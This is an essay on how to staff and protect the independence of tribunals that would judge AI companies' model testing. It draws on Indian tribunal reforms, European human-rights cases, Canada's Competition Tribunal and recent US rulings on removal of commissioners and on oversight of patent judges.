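On 8 May 2019, without waiting for the government to appoint a judicial member, the Commission's chair and two other members held the final hearing of a case about an alleged cartel among companies bidding to count Pune's trees. One bidder, Cadd Systems, argued in the High Court that the hearing was invalid without a judicial member. Justice Bakhru (2019), in *Cadd Systems And Services Private Limited vs Competition Commission Of India*, dismissed the petition. He reasoned that the Mahindra judges had told the government to appoint a judicial member but had not told the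 Commission to stop work, and that preventing it from making final orders would have halted its work. The Competition Act also contains what Indian lawyers call a "Ganga clause", after the river whose waters Hindus believe wash away sins. Under this clause, section 15, no proceeding is invalid merely because of a vacancy or a defect in the Commission's constitution.

This was sensible as a temporary arrangement, but the six months ran out in October 2019, and the Commission was still deciding cases without a judicial member in June 2022. That month it penalised a supplier of plastic tubes to Indian Railways, and one of the firm's partners, for bid-rigging. They appealed, arguing that the missing judicial member was enough to undo the order (Salecha, 2026, *Keshav Bihani vs Competition Commission Of India & Ors*). The appeal tribunal disagreed on 10 April 2026. It relied on section 15 and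 Cadd Systems, according to Saraf and Partners' *Critical Competition* (2026).

The requirement therefore binds the Commission only when the government chooses to make compliance possible. A minister who does not want a judge on the Commission can leave the seat vacant without consequence. The opposite rule would also be harsh, because a resignation could halt every case, much as a loss of quorum does. An AI statute could avoid both problems by letting the chair borrow a judicial member from a standing list, and by ending the protection for defective panels after, say, six months.

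### Members with a stake in the answer

Under European human-rights law, who the members are matters more than how many come from each profession. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal, and the leading case on members from interest groups is *Langborger v. Sweden* (European Court of Human Rights, 1989).

Rolf Langborger, a tenant, wanted to remove a clause in his lease that left his rent to negotiations between landlords' and tenants' organisations. The Swedish court that heard his case had two professional judges and two lay assessors, one nominated by the landlords' federation and one by the tenants' union. In an ordinary rent dispute, the assessors' sympathies would roughly cancel out. But both organisations had an interest in keeping the clause, so both assessors had reason to side against him.

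The Strasbourg court accepted that the assessors were very well qualified and found no sign of personal bias. It still held that the applicant could reasonably fear that they would not be impartial, even though two professional judges sat with them, and that this breached Article 6.

An AI panel could easily reproduce this problem. Suppose the law reserves one seat for a nominee of the AI industry association and another for a nominee of a safety campaign group. The two nominees might balance each other well in Larkfield's case. But if the two groups had negotiated a testing standard together and a small company challenged it as unworkable, both nominees would come from organisations that wanted to keep it. Adding judges would not solve the problem.

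The European Court of Human Rights has not banned tribunals from including members nominated by interest groups. In *AB Kurt Kellermann v. Sweden* (2004), a company complained about Sweden's Labour Court, where members nominated by employers' organisations and unions sit beside judges. The court found no breach, because the nominated members neither shared an interest against the company nor had separate interests that were each opposed to it. In *Luka v. Romania* (2009), it found a breach because lay judges in labour cases lacked sufficient guarantees of independence.

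The earlier case of *Le Compte, Van Leuven and De Meyere v. Belgium* (1981) concerned doctors who had appealed to a disciplinary council with equal numbers of doctors and judges. A judge presided and had a casting vote. The Strasbourg court thought this arrangement a definite assurance of impartiality and did not assume that doctors would be biased in judging other doctors. Engineers judging an AI company are in a similar position, provided they have no closer link to the dispute.

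### Canada's lay members

Canada has been more willing to allow technical majorities. Its Competition Tribunal, created in 1986, combines Federal Court judges with lay members who know about economics, industry, commerce or public affairs. Three to five members hear a case, including at least one judge and one lay member, and a judge presides. Much as in Australia, only the judges decide questions of law. All the members vote on other questions, including mixed questions of fact and law, so the lay members can outvote the judges on whether a merger would harm competition.

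Alex Couture, a Quebec company that processed animal waste, challenged this arrangement when the competition authorities contested its mergers. In 1990 a Quebec judge agreed that the tribunal was not independent enough, but the province's Court of Appeal reversed that decision the following year. It thought a reasonable person who knew how the tribunal worked, including its members' fixed terms and protection from dismissal without cause, would regard it as independent.

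In *Canada v. Southam* (1997), a case about a newspaper publisher that had bought community papers around Vancouver, the Supreme Court of Canada later treated the number of lay members as a point in the tribunal's favour. The tribunal then had places for up to eight lay members and only four judges. The court inferred that parliament valued commercial and economic knowledge above legal skill in this field, and it gave the tribunal's economic judgements some deference. Canada has since changed its rules on deference, but in this case a majority of non-lawyers made judges more willing to trust the tribunal, whereas in India it made them suspicious.

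### Three panels for Larkfield

Suppose first that one judge and two engineers hear Larkfield's case. This would satisfy the Mahindra ruling, which requires one judicial member, and the Canadian approach, especially if the judge alone decides questions of law. It would break the ratio in R. Gandhi if the panel took over a High Court's work, although the 2026 ruling has made that less certain. Under Langborger, the number of engineers matters less than whether either of them has a stake in the result.

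A panel of two judges and one engineer would pass all the numerical tests, but an engineer with a stake in the outcome would still be a problem under Langborger, however many judges sat with her.

A panel made up only of engineers is the riskiest choice. In India, engineers could decide cases alone only if the courts saw the work as administrative, like an information commission's, or if the judge's seat happened to be vacant. Imposing a heavy fine for inadequate testing doesn't look administrative in that sense. European human-rights law is more flexible at first instance. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a fine from a competition authority that was not a court, because the company could take the whole case to judges with full power to review it. A panel of engineers might also make decisions well short of a penalty, such as whether Larkfield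 must run its tests for another two weeks.

Legality aside, the obvious drawback of a judicial majority is that two judges who can't read the logs can outvote the one engineer who can. To estimate roughly how much this might matter, suppose an engineer answers a technical yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a judge 60%, with the figures reversed for a legal question. Suppose also that they vote independently and the majority wins.

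| Panel | Right on a technical question | Right on a legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one engineer | 79% | 92% |
| One judge, two engineers | 92% | 79% |
| Three engineers | 97% | 65% |

A panel of two judges and one engineer gets 79% of technical questions right, which is worse than the engineer would do alone. Adding a second engineer doesn't change that figure if the presiding judge breaks ties. If one judge sits with two engineers and decides the law alone, as in Canada and Australia, the panel gets 92% of technical questions and 90% of legal ones right.

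The percentages are invented, and the assumption of independent votes is unrealistic because judges listen to the engineer before they vote. If they always follow her on technical questions, the panel does as well as she does, at 90%. This is the usual reply to the objection about wasted expertise, and it has some merit. A good judge knows when a colleague understands a subject better. An engineer who fails to persuade two intelligent listeners may have a weak argument, and she can still dissent, as the economist did in the DAF case.

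But a panel that follows its only engineer cannot catch her mistakes, or notice that she judges testing by her former employer's habits. A second engineer could, unless both trained at the same company. In that case, they may make the same mistakes, and the 92% in the table is too high.

Defenders of judicial majorities also argue that judges keep hearings fair. Raveendran described the judicial member as a "bulwark against apprehensions of bias" who ensures a fair hearing and a reasoned decision. That is a strong reason to have a judge on every panel, but not to have two. The better argument for a majority, and the one behind R. Gandhi, is that the other members may depend on the government. Judges should therefore outnumber technical members who are officials on loan from a ministry. If the technical members are outside specialists with secure terms, I think one judge and two engineers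 is the better panel for a case like Larkfield's, with questions of law reserved for the judge.

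## Appointing members and fixing their terms

The argument for letting two engineers outvote a judge holds only if neither engineer depends on a minister with an interest in the case. Their independence depends on who selects the members, how many candidates the minister can choose from, how long a term lasts, whether members can serve again, and who sets the pay and the detailed rules.

India's government and Supreme Court have argued over all of these since 2017. The government is a party to many of the cases that Indian tribunals hear, as it was in the telecom disputes of the 1990s, so it has an interest in who decides them. A government would have a similar interest in who sits on an AI tribunal if Larkfield appealed against a fine that a minister had publicly welcomed.

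### Nine years of rules and rulings

India's Finance Act 2017 let the government set tribunal members' qualifications, selection and terms by issuing rules. The Supreme Court rejected the first rules, and each replacement until 2026 repeated some of the faults. The table draws on Supreme Court Observer's *Madras Bar Association v Union of India*, a case history from a website that follows the court.

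| Version | Names per vacancy | Term | Supreme Court's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 rules | Not in dispute | 3 years | Rejected in *Rojer Mathew*, 2019 |
| 2020 rules | Two or three | 4 years | Rejected in *Madras Bar Association*, 2020 |
| 2021 ordinance | Two | 4 years | Rejected in July 2021 |
| 2021 Act | Two | 4 years | Rejected in November 2025 |
| 2026 Act | One, plus one on a waiting list | 5 years | No ruling yet |

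### Who selects

Under the 2017 rules, a committee of five chose tribunal chairs and judicial members. Only one of the five, the Chief Justice of India or a nominee, had to be a judge. The committee of four that chose administrative members did not need to include a judge. In *Rojer Mathew v South Indian Bank* (2019), five Supreme Court judges held that this "lack of judicial dominance" violated the separation of powers, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court holds the line against executive-legislative attempts to control tribunals*. They extended the principle in *R. Gandhi* that a tribunal doing a court's work needs a court's independence.

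The 2020 rules cut the committee to four but again gave a seat to the top civil servant of the ministry responsible for the tribunal. That ministry is often a party to the tribunal's cases. When the Madras Bar Association challenged these rules, three judges wrote their own scheme. Under it, the committee had four voting members, two of them judges, and the judge in the chair had a casting vote. The ministry's civil servant could attend but not vote.

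The strongest part of this reasoning is that a litigant should not choose its judges, but that does not mean judges should choose them, especially when the candidates are engineers. A retired judge can probably tell whether a candidate will listen to both sides, but not whether she has ever run a serious test of an AI model. A committee that includes independent scientists could keep the ministry out of the selection just as well, although the Indian court has insisted on judges.

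### How many names reach the minister

Suppose a committee's first choice for an AI tribunal is an engineer who has criticised the government's use of AI, and its second choice is someone less outspoken. If the committee must send both names, the minister can appoint the second candidate without giving a reason, but if it sends only the engineer's name, the minister has to appoint her or refuse openly.

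The Supreme Court insisted in 2020 and again in 2021 that only one name be recommended, because a longer list left the real choice to the government. But a single name helps little if the minister can delay acting on it. Under the 2021 ordinance, the government was to act "preferably" within three months of a recommendation. The judges wanted a binding deadline, but Parliament kept the word "preferably" in the 2021 Act.

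### How long, and from what age

The court thought a three-year term too short in Rojer Mathew and a four-year term too short in 2020. It ordered five years, the length it had already chosen in R. Gandhi. It worried that a member on a short term would soon need the government's goodwill to get another. The 2020 ruling also entitled members to reappointment, but at the government's request the court later made them only "eligible" for it, which removed most of the protection.

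The 2020 rules also required lawyers to have 25 years' experience. The court objected that ten years is enough to become a High Court judge. The 2021 ordinance then set a minimum age of 50, which would have kept out many of the same people, and the court rejected that too.

Such a minimum would be worse still for an AI tribunal, because it would probably exclude most of the people who have tested large models for dangerous abilities while admitting senior managers who haven't reviewed test logs in years.

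### Parliament and the court

The July 2021 ruling went two to one against the ordinance. A month later Parliament passed the Tribunals Reforms Act, which restored the four-year term, the two names and the minimum age. It also tied members' allowances to those of civil servants of equivalent rank. On 19 November 2025 Chief Justice Gavai and Justice Chandran struck these provisions down. Gavai wrote that Parliament may cure a constitutional defect but may not "restate or repackage" what the court has rejected. The two judges temporarily reinstated the court's earlier directions and gave the government four months to create an independent commission for tribunals.

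The Attorney General, R. Venkataramani, argued that only the legislature may set qualifications and conditions of service, and that courts cannot make it pass a particular law or design one for it. Gavai accepted that the court cannot dictate a statute's contents, but replied that it can issue binding directions to protect constitutional principles, such as the independence of bodies that do the work of courts.

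The government has a point about the details. It is hard to find a constitutional principle that forbids four-year terms and permits five-year terms, and an elected parliament seems better placed than a court to pick the number. In the Supreme Court Observer, the legal scholars Douglas McDonald-Norman and Arun Thiruvengadam admit that directing is difficult to distinguish from legislating when the directions are so detailed. They answer that the court set a minimum, so Parliament could still give members longer terms or protect them in some other way.

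The government's argument is much weaker on selection. Leaving the matter to the legislature in practice gave civil servants a large say in choosing the people who would judge their own ministries. Elected members did not examine the next law very closely either. Chatterjee reports in *Tribunals Reforms Act, 2026 gets President's assent* that the lower house passed it on 10 August 2026, the day it arrived, without discussion and amid opposition protests. The upper house passed it a day later.

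### Counting the votes in the 2026 law

The Lok Sabha's *Bill No. 153 of 2026* (2026) created a National Tribunals Commission to run selections for 16 kinds of tribunal, including TDSAT, the telecom tribunal. The government can add other tribunals by notification, so it could bring a future AI tribunal under the Commission without a new act. The Commission has a chair and two judicial members, all former senior judges, and two technical members with at least 25 years' experience in fields such as administration, banking or technology.

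The Commission does not vote on candidates as a body. It sets up a selection committee of seven, and only four of them vote. When the post is for an ordinary member, the committee looks like this:

| Seat | Who fills it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial member of the Commission, in the chair | Government, after consulting the Chief Justice | 1, plus a casting vote |
| Technical member of the Commission | Government | 1 |
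| Retired High Court judge | Chair of the Commission | 1 |
| Senior civil servant | Government | 1 |
| Two experts who assessed the candidates | Commission's secretariat | 0 |
| Secretary of the Commission | Government | 0 |

If the two judges agree, their view prevails, because the chair's casting vote breaks a two-two tie. The judge who chairs the committee loses only when all three other members are opposed. This appears to provide the judicial dominance the court asked for, but only when both judges are present. If the retired judge's seat is empty, the two non-judges can outvote the chair two to one. The Bill also provides that a vacancy does not by itself invalidate the committee's proceedings, much as the "Ganga clause" does for India's competition commission.

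The government made a real concession by cutting the number of civil servants with votes from two under the 2021 Act to one. But the committee's chair, who used to be the Chief Justice or a Supreme Court judge of his choice, now comes from a Commission that the government appoints. The Press Information Bureau's *Reforming India's Tribunal System* (2026), the government's case for the law, describes the Commission as "judiciary-led". Three of its five members are former judges, but that does not settle whether they are independent of the government that appointed them.

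An AI tribunal should not copy this treatment of experts. The two people best able to tell a skilled tester from someone who only speaks well write an assessment, but four others, who may know nothing about AI, decide how much weight to give it. Some caution about experts is reasonable, because specialists in a small field may have worked with the candidates or for the same companies. Giving the Commission's technical seat on the committee to an outside specialist with no such ties would be a simple improvement, and the judges would still decide the outcome whenever they agreed.

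### What the government keeps

Even so, the 2026 law leaves the government with a good deal of control:

- It appoints all five members of the Commission. It must consult the Chief Justice about the three former judges but not about the technical members. It also appoints the secretary who runs the Commission's staff.
- It makes the rules on tribunal members' qualifications, pay and conditions of service. The Commission can regulate narrower matters, such as how to score applications, after consulting the government.
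- It gives the Commission whatever money it "may deem appropriate", once Parliament has approved the spending.
- It makes the appointment when a member whose five years have ended applies for another term.
- It has the last word on removing members, in some cases only after an inquiry.

"Consult" may be the most important word in the law. The constitution uses similar language for appointing Supreme Court judges, and it took long litigation to establish that a group of senior judges could overrule the government on those appointments. Supreme Court Observer's *New tribunal law raises more questions than answers* points out that nobody knows whether the government may reject the Chief Justice's opinion on a Commission member. If it may, the judges' votes on the selection committee matter much less than the table suggests.

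The government's rule-making power could reopen old disputes. The Bill contains no minimum age, but the government could try to restore one through the rules on qualifications. The Bill protects members appointed under the 2021 Act from pay cuts during their terms, but not members appointed later. A technical member who has left a well-paid job would have good reason to want that protection in the statute.

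The Press Information Bureau describes a funding process in which tribunals report what they need and the Commission assesses their requests, but the Bill contains no such process. The tribunals still depend partly on their ministries for staff and premises, which can be awkward. Some debt recovery tribunals have worked in buildings owned by public-sector banks, their main litigants.

The waiting list is a smaller weakness. The committee recommends one person for each vacancy and adds a reserve, but the Bill does not specify when the government may appoint the reserve. The Law Advice's *Challenge To Tribunals Reforms Act* reported an allegation, made in the hearings on the 2021 Act, that the government was appointing people from the waiting list ahead of higher-ranked candidates. An AI law could allow the reserve to be appointed only if the first choice withdraws or fails a security check,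 and require written reasons.

Indian commentators disagree more about how much credit the law deserves than about what it does. Singh (2026), in *Who Appoints Appointers?*, accepts that Parliament has taken appointments away from the ministries but sees the old independence problem in the Commission itself. Raina, in *Does the Tribunals Reforms Act 2026 meet the standard*, concludes that the law satisfies the letter of the court's rulings but not their broader principle. That seems right, since the five-year term, the single recommended name and the judge's casting vote answer the specific objections, but the government still appoints the people who do the selecting.

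### In force, with no ruling yet

The Ministry of Law and Justice (2026) brought the whole Act into force on 25 August 2026. No challenge to the Act appears to have reached the Supreme Court yet, but the Supreme Court Observer article predicts more litigation once the government issues rules on members' qualifications.

It is not clear whether the Commission is working yet. The company law appeal tribunal got a new chair in November, the retired Supreme Court judge Rajesh Bindal (Mittal, 2026, *Former Supreme Court Judge Justice Rajesh Bindal Appointed NCLAT Chairperson*). His appointment does not show whether the Commission is working, because the Act lets selection committees formed under the old law finish their work.

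The long dispute has also left the tribunals short of settled members. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Extends Tenure Of All Tribunal Chairpersons/Members* describes a "legal vacuum" after the 2025 ruling, and the court extended expiring terms until 8 September 2026. A week after that date, the court asked the government whether retiring members could stay for another month, according to Hindustan Times' *SC seeks Centre’s stand on 1-mnth extension for Tribunals members* (2026). The court also kept three members of the National Green Tribunal, which hears environmental cases, in office until their replacements arrive. LiveLaw reports that one of them is an expert member.

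A new AI law should set out what happens when a successor is appointed late. It could let the sitting member stay on for up to six months until the successor arrives, and finish any case she has begun to hear. Without a time limit, a minister could keep her on from month to month, which would make her more dependent on the government than any four-year term would.

### One long term or several short ones

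Arvind Datar, who has argued the bar association's tribunal cases for many years, says in *Legal Notes by Arvind Datar* that a five-year term is too short. He argues that no successful lawyer will abandon a practice for five years, especially since former members cannot appear before the same tribunal afterwards, and he knows of no confirmed reappointment. He cites a Supreme Court judge's warning in 1987 that a five-year term would put off well-qualified candidates, and adds that many members new to a subject need at least two years to understand it.

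Terms elsewhere are mostly somewhat longer. Judges of the Unified Patent Court serve six years, members of Canada's Competition Tribunal up to seven, and US nuclear commissioners five. All can be reappointed. In 2010, the European Court of Human Rights replaced renewable six-year terms with a single nine-year term to make its judges more independent.

Some evidence suggests that the prospect of renewal affects decisions. Joanna Shepherd's *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (2009) found that US state supreme court judges who needed a governor or legislature to reappoint them were more likely to vote for the government's side. These were generalist judges in another country, so the size of the effect may not carry over to engineers on a tribunal, but the incentive is the same. If Larkfield's case arrives in the fourth year of a member's five-year term, she knows that the minister with the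 data centre will soon decide whether she keeps her job.

The usual argument for long terms is that members improve with practice. An AI engineer will get better at running hearings and writing decisions, but her technical knowledge may be at its best on the day she arrives. An engineer who stopped building and testing models in December 2021 did so eleven months before ChatGPT came out. In December 2026, at the end of a five-year term, she would be judging how well Larkfield had tested a model that can work unaided for hours. After nine years away, she might know the subject mainly from other people's evidence.

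Short renewable terms would let a government decline to reappoint members who had fallen behind. It could also drop members who had ruled against it, and outsiders could not easily tell which reason applied. It would be safer for a judge-led committee to decide renewals on published criteria, although a member might then start writing decisions to please the committee.

A single term of about six years, with staggered appointments, is probably the better compromise. A tribunal with six technical members would replace one each year, so Larkfield could face a panel with one engineer who left a testing team last year and another who has decided a dozen cases. The law could also give members paid time each year to work with a public testing institute, which would help keep their knowledge current without giving anyone power over their jobs.

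However, an engineer who joins at 35 will leave at 41 with most of her career ahead of her, and the companies she has been judging are among her most likely employers. A single term removes the temptation to please the minister, but not the temptation to please Larkfield. A fixed term also protects her only if the government cannot dismiss her at will. President Trump has dismissed members of several US commissions in this way.

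## Limiting political removal and supervision

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, makes rules, investigates companies and decides cases, as an AI commission might. Its five members have seven-year terms, and by statute a president could remove one early only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump accused neither of them of these things, but told them that keeping them on would not fit his administration's priorities.

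A for-cause removal rule allows officials to be dismissed only for stated reasons. Without one, a seven-year term sets only the maximum time a member can serve. Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sued to get her job back and at first won. But on 29 June 2026, six of the nine US Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners with a for-cause removal rule.

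### The argument in Slaughter

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, argued in five steps:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president. Its drafters considered a council and rejected it, partly because voters cannot tell whom to blame when several people are in charge.
2. No president can do all the work alone, so Congress creates offices to help. The people in those offices use the president's power, not their own.
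3. A president who answers for how they use it must be able to dismiss them at will. The Constitution does not mention such dismissals, but the first Congress assumed in 1789 that the president already had this power, and the Supreme Court confirmed it in 1926.
4. The FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, when it sues companies in federal court and when it decides cases itself.
5. The president must therefore be able to dismiss its members at will.

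For technical adjudicators, the most important claim is that deciding cases inside an agency is executive work. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection for FTC commissioners because it regarded the agency's work as "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative". Roberts rejected these labels. An agency that enforces a statute against a private company exercises executive power, he wrote, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". Holding a hearing first or having experts vote does not change this. An engineer on a federal AI commission who voted to fine Larkfield would be using the president's power, and the president could dismiss her the next day.

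Roberts also doubted that protecting officials from removal produces expert government. He argued that officials who are free of the president often just become more subservient to Congress, citing a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now one of the three dissenting justices. The 1935 case, the leading one for shielding experts from politics, concerned an FTC commissioner named William Humphrey. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, noted that Humphrey was a former congressman with close connections to the Northwest lumber industry, which the FTC had investigated.

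### The objections

Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution's silence on removal leaves the matter to Congress and the president, who had been creating such agencies together for about 140 years. She accepted that officials should answer to the president but thought impartial administration matters too. In 1789 James Madison, one of the Constitution's main drafters, had seen strong reasons to protect a Treasury official whose duties resembled a judge's. Roberts replied that Madison's actual proposal would have let the president dismiss that official at any time. Roberts appears to be right about the proposal, but Madison's reasoning still suggests that he thought judging was a special case.

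Sotomayor's practical argument is stronger. The law allows no more than three of the five FTC commissioners to come from one party, but a president can now dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners. Under the old rule, presidents already had a good deal of influence over the agency because they chose its chair and shaped its budget, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next. They could also dismiss a commissioner who neglected her work.

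Even Gorsuch was uneasy about where the ruling leads. Congress gave these agencies wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, possibly because it believed no president would control them. They can still judge disputes in-house, he wrote, "but now the house is white". A company that falls out with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, then face a hostile rule from another and then a prosecution. He would return many of these disputes to judges and juries.

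### An exception for the central bank

In August 2025 Trump had also tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), citing an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before she took office. Governors serve 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued on the same day as *Slaughter*, five Supreme Court justices let her stay in office while the litigation continues. Roberts again wrote the opinion, joined by Justice Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters.

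Roberts based the exception for the Federal Reserve on history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, were free of presidential control because their founders feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin the banks' credit. A similar argument could apply to AI, since a finding that Larkfield's model is safe is much less useful if people suspect that the White House ordered it. But the exception depends on a historical connection to those early banks, which no AI regulator has. Congress could not simply give the job to the Federal Reserve either. Roberts added in a footnote that the ruling does not suggest Congress could assign it regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

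Not every justice accepted this exception. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, quotes Justice Thomas's view that the Constitution lets a president remove executive officers at will. Justice Sotomayor, by contrast, objected that the majority had not explained why only monetary policy deserves protection.

The Cook decision is most useful to drafters where for-cause removal is still lawful. That includes most other democracies and, because Slaughter concerns only the federal government, probably many American states. The word "cause" alone leaves much about the grounds and procedure for removal undecided. The Supreme Court held that, before any final decision, Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. A social media post demanding her resignation did not meet these requirements. The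 accusation must also show that she is unfit for the post, not merely that the president would prefer a "more congenial" replacement.

The accusation a technical member of an AI panel is most likely to face is about her past ties to the industry, such as an old shareholding she forgot to declare. The statute should specify whether this is grounds for dismissal, who investigates it and how long she has to reply. Otherwise a minister could easily find a reason to dismiss her just before she votes.

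### What the justices left open

Roberts declined to decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims. These judges serve 15-year terms and hear disputes, but do not write regulations or choose which companies to pursue. A new AI court on this model, with engineers among its judges, probably offers the best chance of protecting technical adjudicators at federal level, though that protection might not survive a legal challenge. Sotomayor pointed out that if deciding cases inside an agency is executive power, the majority needs a reason to treat these courts differently, and it gave none.

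Congress could also put an AI court inside the ordinary federal judiciary, where only impeachment can remove a judge. The Constitution does not require federal judges to be lawyers, so engineers could serve on the court. But they would serve for life, so an engineer appointed at 40 might still be judging tests of AI models at 75.

Congress's power to restrict the dismissal of "inferior officers", who work under someone the president has appointed with the Senate's consent, is also unclear. Earlier rulings allowed such restrictions for some of these officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the new ruling puts those restrictions in question. It may also affect civil servants and administrative law judges, who hold hearings inside agencies. Gillian Metzger, a law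 professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and that it made no exception for civil service protections.

The ruling could conceivably help administrative law judges. One objection to their job security was that it had two layers, because judges protected from removal worked under commissioners who were also protected. The Supreme Court rejected such an arrangement for an accounting regulator in 2010. Now that a president can dismiss the commissioners, only one layer is left, which may be easier to defend. However, Roberts quoted with approval Madison's description of a chain of dependence running from the president down to "the lowest officers".

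### What Congress can still do

Designers of a federal AI commission with powers like the FTC's should assume that the president will be able to remove its members at will. The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that Congress still appears to have. Congress can require a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority, and it can make more posts subject to Senate approval. It can also prescribe the procedure an agency must follow, a power the Supreme Court has never questioned for rules that apply generally. Finally, it can take powers back, although a president may veto the attempt.

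Suppose a commission has five seats, three of which belong to the president's party, and the statute requires four votes to penalise a company. A president who wants to punish a company then needs at least one vote from the other party. Dismissing the two opposing members doesn't help, because the remaining three cannot reach four votes. The statute must keep the threshold at four even when seats are vacant. If it instead required four fifths of the members in office, the president could dismiss the two opposing members and the remaining three could impose the penalty.

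The same rule is useless if the president wants to protect Larkfield, since dismissing two commissioners or leaving two seats empty would end the case. This worry is realistic because the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and workers, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump dismissed a member, and it could not issue decisions for most of that year. Quorum and supermajority rules can prevent a president from using a commission against a company, but they cannot make it act against one the president favors. Congress could partly fix this by letting injured parties go to court whenever the commission has lacked a quorum for, say, six months.

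Procedural rules can also expose pressure that they cannot prevent. A statute could require the commission to publish each member's vote and reasons, and to put any message from the White House about a pending case in the public file. A president might challenge the second requirement as an intrusion. Even with both requirements in place, the president could dismiss an engineer for voting against Larkfield, but the public would know how she had voted and why.

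### The patent board

A minister can influence an adjudicator without threatening her job. The best evidence comes from the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, part of the US Patent and Trademark Office. Since 2012 companies have been able to ask the board to cancel a patent they think the office should never have granted. Three of the board's judges hear each case the office opens. The law requires these judges to have both legal knowledge and scientific ability, so they are not purely technical adjudicators, but no other American agency has as many technically trained people deciding disputes.

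The office's Director is a political appointee. The Commerce Secretary appoints the judges, who have ordinary civil service protection against dismissal. Until 2021, the Director could not directly overturn their rulings.

That changed because of a dispute over a patent on a surgical device. Three judges cancelled the patent, which belonged to the device maker Arthrex, after its rival Smith & Nephew challenged it. Arthrex argued that the judges had too much power for people the president had not appointed with the Senate's consent. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), five Supreme Court justices agreed, holding that an inferior officer cannot make a final decision for the executive branch that no superior can review.

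The appeals court had tried to fix this by removing the judges' job protection, so that a superior could at least dismiss them. The Supreme Court instead let the Director review their decisions. Arthrex still lost, because the acting head of the office declined to change the judges' ruling against it, and the appeals court upheld that ruling in 2022.

Arthrex and Slaughter together leave little room to shield an American AI agency's technical members from political control. If their decisions are final within the executive branch, they are probably too senior for Congress to protect from dismissal. If they rank lower, Congress may still be able to protect their jobs, but a political appointee will probably need the power to overrule them. Under the second arrangement, the engineer who finds against Larkfield at least keeps her post when the agency's head reverses her, and the head has to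 do so openly.

Supervision of the patent judges had often been less open. In early 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed all 234 of the board's non-management and lead judges, and 204 (87%) replied. GAO's *Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2022) reports that 75% of respondents said oversight by the Director or the board's managers had affected their independence. IPWatchdog (2022), a patent news site, reported that nearly a quarter described the effect as large. Among respondents who had worked on the trials created in 2012, 67% had felt pressure to change some aspect of a decision after managers reviewed the draft.

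The response rate was high, so even if none of the 30 judges who didn't reply had felt any effect, the share affected would still be about 65%. But "affected" could mean anything from a manager's remark about wording to an instruction to reverse the result. Some judges told GAO that managers stayed out of most cases and, when they stepped in, mainly looked at certain issues, such as whether a case should go ahead. The survey doesn't show how many patent owners or challengers won or lost because of management.

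Several former judges told Law360 that they had not felt the pressure that most survey respondents reported (*New Policy Seen As Easing PTAB Judges Pressure Concerns*, 2022). They may have served under other managers or left before the practice became common. A few interviews cannot outweigh a survey of nearly the whole board, but they are a reason to think that the pressure varied.

The secrecy is at least as worrying as the pressure. GAO found that the parties generally did not know how managers oversaw decisions. The judges were sometimes unsure who had reviewed a draft, or whether they had to accept the comments. If that happened in Larkfield's case, the company's lawyers would spend days answering the concerns of three judges while a fourth person, whom they had never heard of, asked for changes to the ruling.

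The office responded quite well. In May 2022 it made review by managers optional and stopped the Director from taking part in decisions before their release. A June 2024 rule made these changes permanent. Colleagues on the board may still comment on a draft, but the panel can ignore their comments without affecting the judges' performance reviews. The Director can still overturn a decision after its release, when the public can see who overturned it.

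### Control over which cases open

The 2024 rule protected judges while they wrote their decisions, but a Director can also control the board by choosing its cases. The patent statute lets the Director decide whether to open a case, and for years Directors delegated that decision to the board's judges. On 17 October 2025 the new Director, John Squires, announced that he would again decide himself whether to open each new trial, after consulting at least three judges. Parties generally cannot appeal a decision on whether to open a case.

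In an open letter, Squires argued that the change followed the statute, because Congress had assigned the decision to the Director. He said it would also remove the appearance that judges were filling their own docket, since every case they opened gave the board more work. And it would make clear who was responsible, which he expected to increase public trust.

The first reason is correct as a reading of the statute. The second also has some merit, because the change reduces the risk of confirmation bias that Clifford Chance saw in Britain's plans for competition cases. But Squires can also review the board's final decisions, so one political appointee now has power over both the beginning and the end of a case. The argument about responsibility is less convincing because he announced many of his early decisions in brief notices without detailed reasons.

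The office granted about two thirds of requests in 2024. That share was already falling before October 2025, because the acting Director had begun to refuse more cases on discretionary grounds, and it fell further after Squires took over. The decline shows how much one person can change without altering any judge's ruling. It doesn't prove that decisions got worse, because many patent owners thought the board had been cancelling too many patents, and a new Director may legitimately agree with them.

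The number of judges also fell 22%, from 231 in 2024 to 180 in 2026. Not all of the drop was due to the takeover, since many federal employees left in 2025 when the administration cut staff across the government, and a board with fewer cases needs fewer judges. Still, if a later Director wants to open more cases, it will take years to replace that many people with both legal and scientific training.

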